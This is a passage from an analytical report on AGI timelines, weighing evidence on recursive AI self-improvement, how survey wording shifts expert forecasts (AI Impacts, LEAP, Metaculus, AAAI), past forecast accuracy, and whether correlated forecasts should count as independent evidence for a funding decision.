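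The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain from each new point to be rising. Their calculation is therefore good evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but weak evidence about the next two years. Outsiders also can't tell whether the loop is sustaining itself just by watching the speed of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, and finds that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number stays below 1, for example because developers keep buying chips.

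### Faster algorithms without general intelligence

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at making training code efficient, and at mathematics and games, while improving slowly at managing people or running a clinic.

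Progress could also stall after a spurt. Suppose training has two parts that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that part's computation by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half, and improving that part further saves almost nothing. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a chip running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its output.

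But narrow progress can lead to broader advances. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its parameters during use. Such continual learning would remove one of the strongest reasons to think that today's systems are not early versions of AGI.

### Whether AI can find missing ideas

Hattiangadi and colleagues doubt that this will happen. They object that nobody has a roadmap, and they argue that writing and debugging code doesn't show an ability to make conceptual breakthroughs. If people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, they ask, why would the machines that people build know?

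Skeptics are right that coding skill is not enough. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, agents did all the engineering but chose badly among their ideas. Chan and colleagues' model treats research effort as a quantity, which implies that more effort will find any missing idea. In their supplementary material, they accept that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. They give this as a reason smarter models could matter more than the formula implies, but it is equally a reason millions of copies of a mediocre model could matter less.

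The question about machines is less persuasive, because researchers often find methods they could not have described beforehand. Much of the progress in AI has come from trying many variations and keeping what works, and agents can do a great deal of that. There is also some evidence that models' judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next research step with its researchers' choices, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic ran this test on its own models, and choosing the next step in an existing project takes less originality than starting a new line of research.

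Outside measurements could separate the two views much better than another coding score:

| Measurement | Result that favours Chan and colleagues | Result that favours Hattiangadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly give some research teams far more AI labour but no more chips | Their discoveries increase nearly in proportion | They run out of useful improvements within months |
| Have independent judges trace where each important new training method came from | AI proposes a growing share | AI supplies faster code and fine-tuning for people's ideas |
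| Have outside teams test AI-proposed methods on models of several sizes | The gains persist as models grow | The gains shrink or appear only on benchmarks |
| Test each new model on private work unlike its training tasks | Scores rise along with coding scores | The gap widens |

Collecting most of this evidence requires the companies' cooperation. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers. Sarma and colleagues explain that voluntary reporting may fall short because a company that publishes such figures alone risks helping its competitors and attracting regulators' attention. They suggest shared industry commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments.

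As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, computing power is the bottleneck, and millions of automated researchers would add much less than Chan and colleagues suggest. The answers would still be guesses by people inside the companies, and the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

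## What surveys and forecasts add

Surveys also collect guesses, but the guesses are about AGI itself and come from thousands of people instead of one company's staff. Respondents can draw on knowledge that published results leave out, such as which ideas failed in their own laboratories. A good forecaster can also combine trends, trials and theoretical doubts into the single probability, p, needed for a funding decision.

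Nobody knows how reliable these probabilities are. Researchers test forecasts of recurring events such as rain by comparing hundreds of them with what happened. If it rains on about 10 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance, those forecasts are well calibrated. AGI forecasts can't be tested this way yet, because AGI is a single event that hasn't happened. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers aren't trained in forecasting, that superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and that no data show which group to trust more on AGI.

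The record so far also tends to make cautious forecasters look more accurate than bold ones, whoever turns out to be right. Musk's forecast for 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of 2100 can't fail until AGI arrives or the century ends.

### How wording moves the answers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the combined forecast, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date had been 2060 a year earlier, and it was 2042 in AI Impacts' next survey.

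In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation. They put the chance at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. These answers conflict with the ones about tasks, because a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could also do every job. Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, which counts against Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Most of the 69-year gap seems instead to come from the wording. The occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thinking about a real job may have brought more obstacles to mind.

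The question's wording could change a funding decision. A rough interpolation of the answers about tasks gives a 20% to 30% chance by the end of 2036, given that HLMI has not arrived yet. The answers about occupations give less than 10%. The example security programme breaks even at 10%, so only the answers about tasks would justify it.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026, in which panellists estimated how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a system must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical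 occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The median date, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of agreement by 2050 to about 40% (0.8 × 50%) and moves the even-odds date to about 2057. The probability of agreement by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

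A question about what the panel will agree on can be settled clearly, but panellists might argue for years after such a system exists, so the date could be later than AGI itself. LEAP's first survey had worse problems. It made people choose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that there was no "none of these" option, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no accurate answer.

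The question also asked panellists to predict how the panel would vote. Experts who expect 25% of their colleagues to pick rapid progress may themselves give it a different probability. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out that it had confused the two figures.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers earn points for accurate predictions, give much earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By late July it was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The question requires one system to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on sets of exam and programming questions. A second question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier tests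 and a median of August 2028. Neither question requires a system to hold a job, so both dates are for something less than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. The first question does include a physical task, the model car, which LEAP leaves out.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by | Rough chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines are better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 20–30% |
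| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | Under 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 2057 | About 15% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four kinds of test | October 2032 | Over 50% |

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict a milestone before AGI, when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group expects reaching this milestone to speed up later AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group had moved its dates slightly earlier and become somewhat more confident in them. The original version of its model relied on METR's time horizon, so a funder who has already counted the doubling trend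 should not count this forecast as separate evidence.

### What 76% of AI researchers doubted

The survey result skeptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. In its 2025 survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* made the result sound like the view of the whole field.

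Of the 475 respondents in AAAI (2025), about 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* treats the 76% as a share of all 475, but it may well be a share of a smaller group. If half of the respondents answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 180 people. The respondents also answered before March 2025, so they had not seen any 2026 systems.

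Even if the figure is representative, it is a share of people, so it doesn't mean that scaling has a 24% chance of working. Respondents who chose "unlikely" could have had different probabilities in mind. US intelligence agencies have a standard for such words, in which "unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 45% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. AAAI's respondents were not using that scale, but it shows how wide a range of probabilities such words can cover.

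The earlier planner put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50% if known methods suffice and 10% if they don't. Using those figures, someone who thought known methods had a 30% chance of sufficing would put the overall chance at 22%. The earlier skeptic, who gave known methods a 10% chance, arrived at 14%. Both could answer in a survey that scaling is unlikely to work, and both should still approve the example security programme.

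That conclusion depends on the chance that somebody finds another method, which the survey question did not cover. If that chance were 2% instead of 10%, the skeptic's estimate would be about 7%, and the skeptic should reject the programme. The 76% is therefore good evidence that researchers doubted the main technical route in early 2025 and a fair reason to hesitate before spending public money on it, but it gives little guidance on how much to prepare.

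*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. Some may have chosen the first option because they thought AGI was far away, and others because they thought it was dangerously close, so the result bears more on whether to fund a race to AGI than on whether AGI is feasible. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing AGI research until safety mechanisms exist.

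### How accurate forecasts have been

The best-known study of old AI forecasts is by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

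This is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but not to think that AGI is far away. Any forecast whose date passes before AGI arrives is a failure, so a collection of resolved forecasts compiled even a month before AGI could contain only failures. The habit of saying "about 20 years" also fits recent forecasts less well, since Metaculus's median was 50 years away in 2020 and is now about six.

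Nobody can check the long-range forecasts yet, so researchers check shorter-range ones by the same people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. It reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, of the gold-level performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times, so this miss proves little by itself.

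However, LEAP's panellists later made similar mistakes. In spring 2026, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate but much slower than the rate since 2024. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If this task length doubled every four months from Mythos's level, models would reach eight hours in about half a year.

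The panel may also have expected a mathematical milestone too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which probably solves one of these problems, appeared about a year after the forecast.

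The panel's experts also disagreed widely, which a funder who sees only the median could easily miss. A quarter of them gave the mathematical milestone a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Across all questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

By contrast, people who expect very fast progress have tended to overestimate its pace. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that most qualitative ones were on schedule, but measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025,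 but the best scored about 75%. Faulty tests in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall.

At 65% of the predicted pace, something the scenario expected in two years would take just over three. A one-year delay matters a great deal to a company deciding what to build next, but much less to a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within ten years. The grade also covers only the first months of the scenario, and most of the predicted acceleration comes later.

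Expert panels have therefore forecast measurable short-range results too low or too late, while the best-known fast scenario forecast them too high. The AGI dates shouldn't be corrected by the same amounts, because LEAP's panellists underestimated progress on mathematics and software tasks, which computers can check, and AGI also requires success at messier work. If benchmark gains carry over poorly to such work, a panel could be too pessimistic about benchmarks and still be right about AGI. The misses are a good reason to suspect that LEAP's 2050 date is somewhat late, but they don't show by how much.

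### RAND's rating of the signals

Sarma and colleagues rate how robust six kinds of signal are, rather than choosing a date. They give high ratings to capital investment, growth in training compute, and the movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as low.

According to the note under them, the ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts AGI, so a signal can rate highly and still be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Training compute, for example, is easy to measure and has grown steadily for years, but nobody knows how much AGI needs, as the wide range of estimates from Cotra's biological anchors shows.

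Capital investment does not seem to deserve its high rating even by that standard. It is certainly consistent, and the sums are new. Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge and the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s, received roughly $500 million over a decade. The big technology companies now spend hundreds of times that on AI infrastructure each year.

But the signal is hardly independent, because the spending partly reflects the companies' own forecasts and their fear of rivals. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this and add that these companies have few comparably attractive uses for their money. A medium rating would fit their description better.

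The low rating for specific dates is easier to defend, because the wording of a question can by itself shift them a long way. A funder still needs dates, since p is the chance of AGI by a particular date. A range of dates from several differently worded questions is more useful than a single median or a general statement that AGI is getting closer.

### Whether forecasts that move together are independent

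Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computing models, which they describe as independent methods. They later weaken this claim considerably by warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

Forecasts can move together because forecasters copy one another or because they respond to the same events. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after AI Impacts had finished one survey and before it began the next. Metaculus users saw ChatGPT too, and Cotra had already moved her median to an earlier date because AI was progressing faster than she expected. These may all be sensible reactions, but a funder who has already taken this progress into account would count it again by treating each forecast as additional evidence.

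Suppose, with invented figures, that the shifts in the survey, the market and the computing model each justify a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three shifts were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the earlier skeptic's estimate from 14% to about 57%. If they all reflected the same piece of evidence, they would raise it only to about 25%. If the skeptic had already counted that evidence, the estimate should stay at 14%.

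Large surveys have the same difficulty. When n people make equally uncertain forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, their average is as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 2,778 respondents and an invented correlation of 0.2, the result is about five. Researchers who read the same papers and use the same models could easily have errors that correlated. Surveying thousands more of them would make the median more precise without making it much more likely to be right.

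Which surveys a funder compares also matters. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, found even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. LEAP's conditional median is 2050 and AI Impacts' latest is 2042, but the older survey set a much lower bar, asking about machines that match a typical human in most professions. The similar dates therefore don't show that opinion has stayed the same for 13 years. The shift is clearest when the same organisation repeats the same question. LEAP has existed only since 2025, but among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most probably be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months.

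Asking the same question repeatedly can also show whether forecasters react too slowly to new evidence. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would make it now. AI Impacts' median went from 2060 to 2047, then 2042, and Metaculus's went from about 2070 to 2033, then 2032. If slow reactions caused this pattern, today's dates are probably still too late, but a few large surprises could also have caused it.

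Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and that his group's dates became earlier again in 2026. Revising in both directions looks more like a response to evidence than a drift with general opinion, though it doesn't show that his dates are right.

A funder could measure how much forecasters copy earlier predictions by showing a random half of a panel the previous panel's answers before asking for new forecasts. If that half's answers were much closer to the old median than the other half's, much of the agreement among forecasters would be imitation. The test would work best on questions whose earlier answers were never published, because most panellists already know the well-known predictions of when AGI will arrive.
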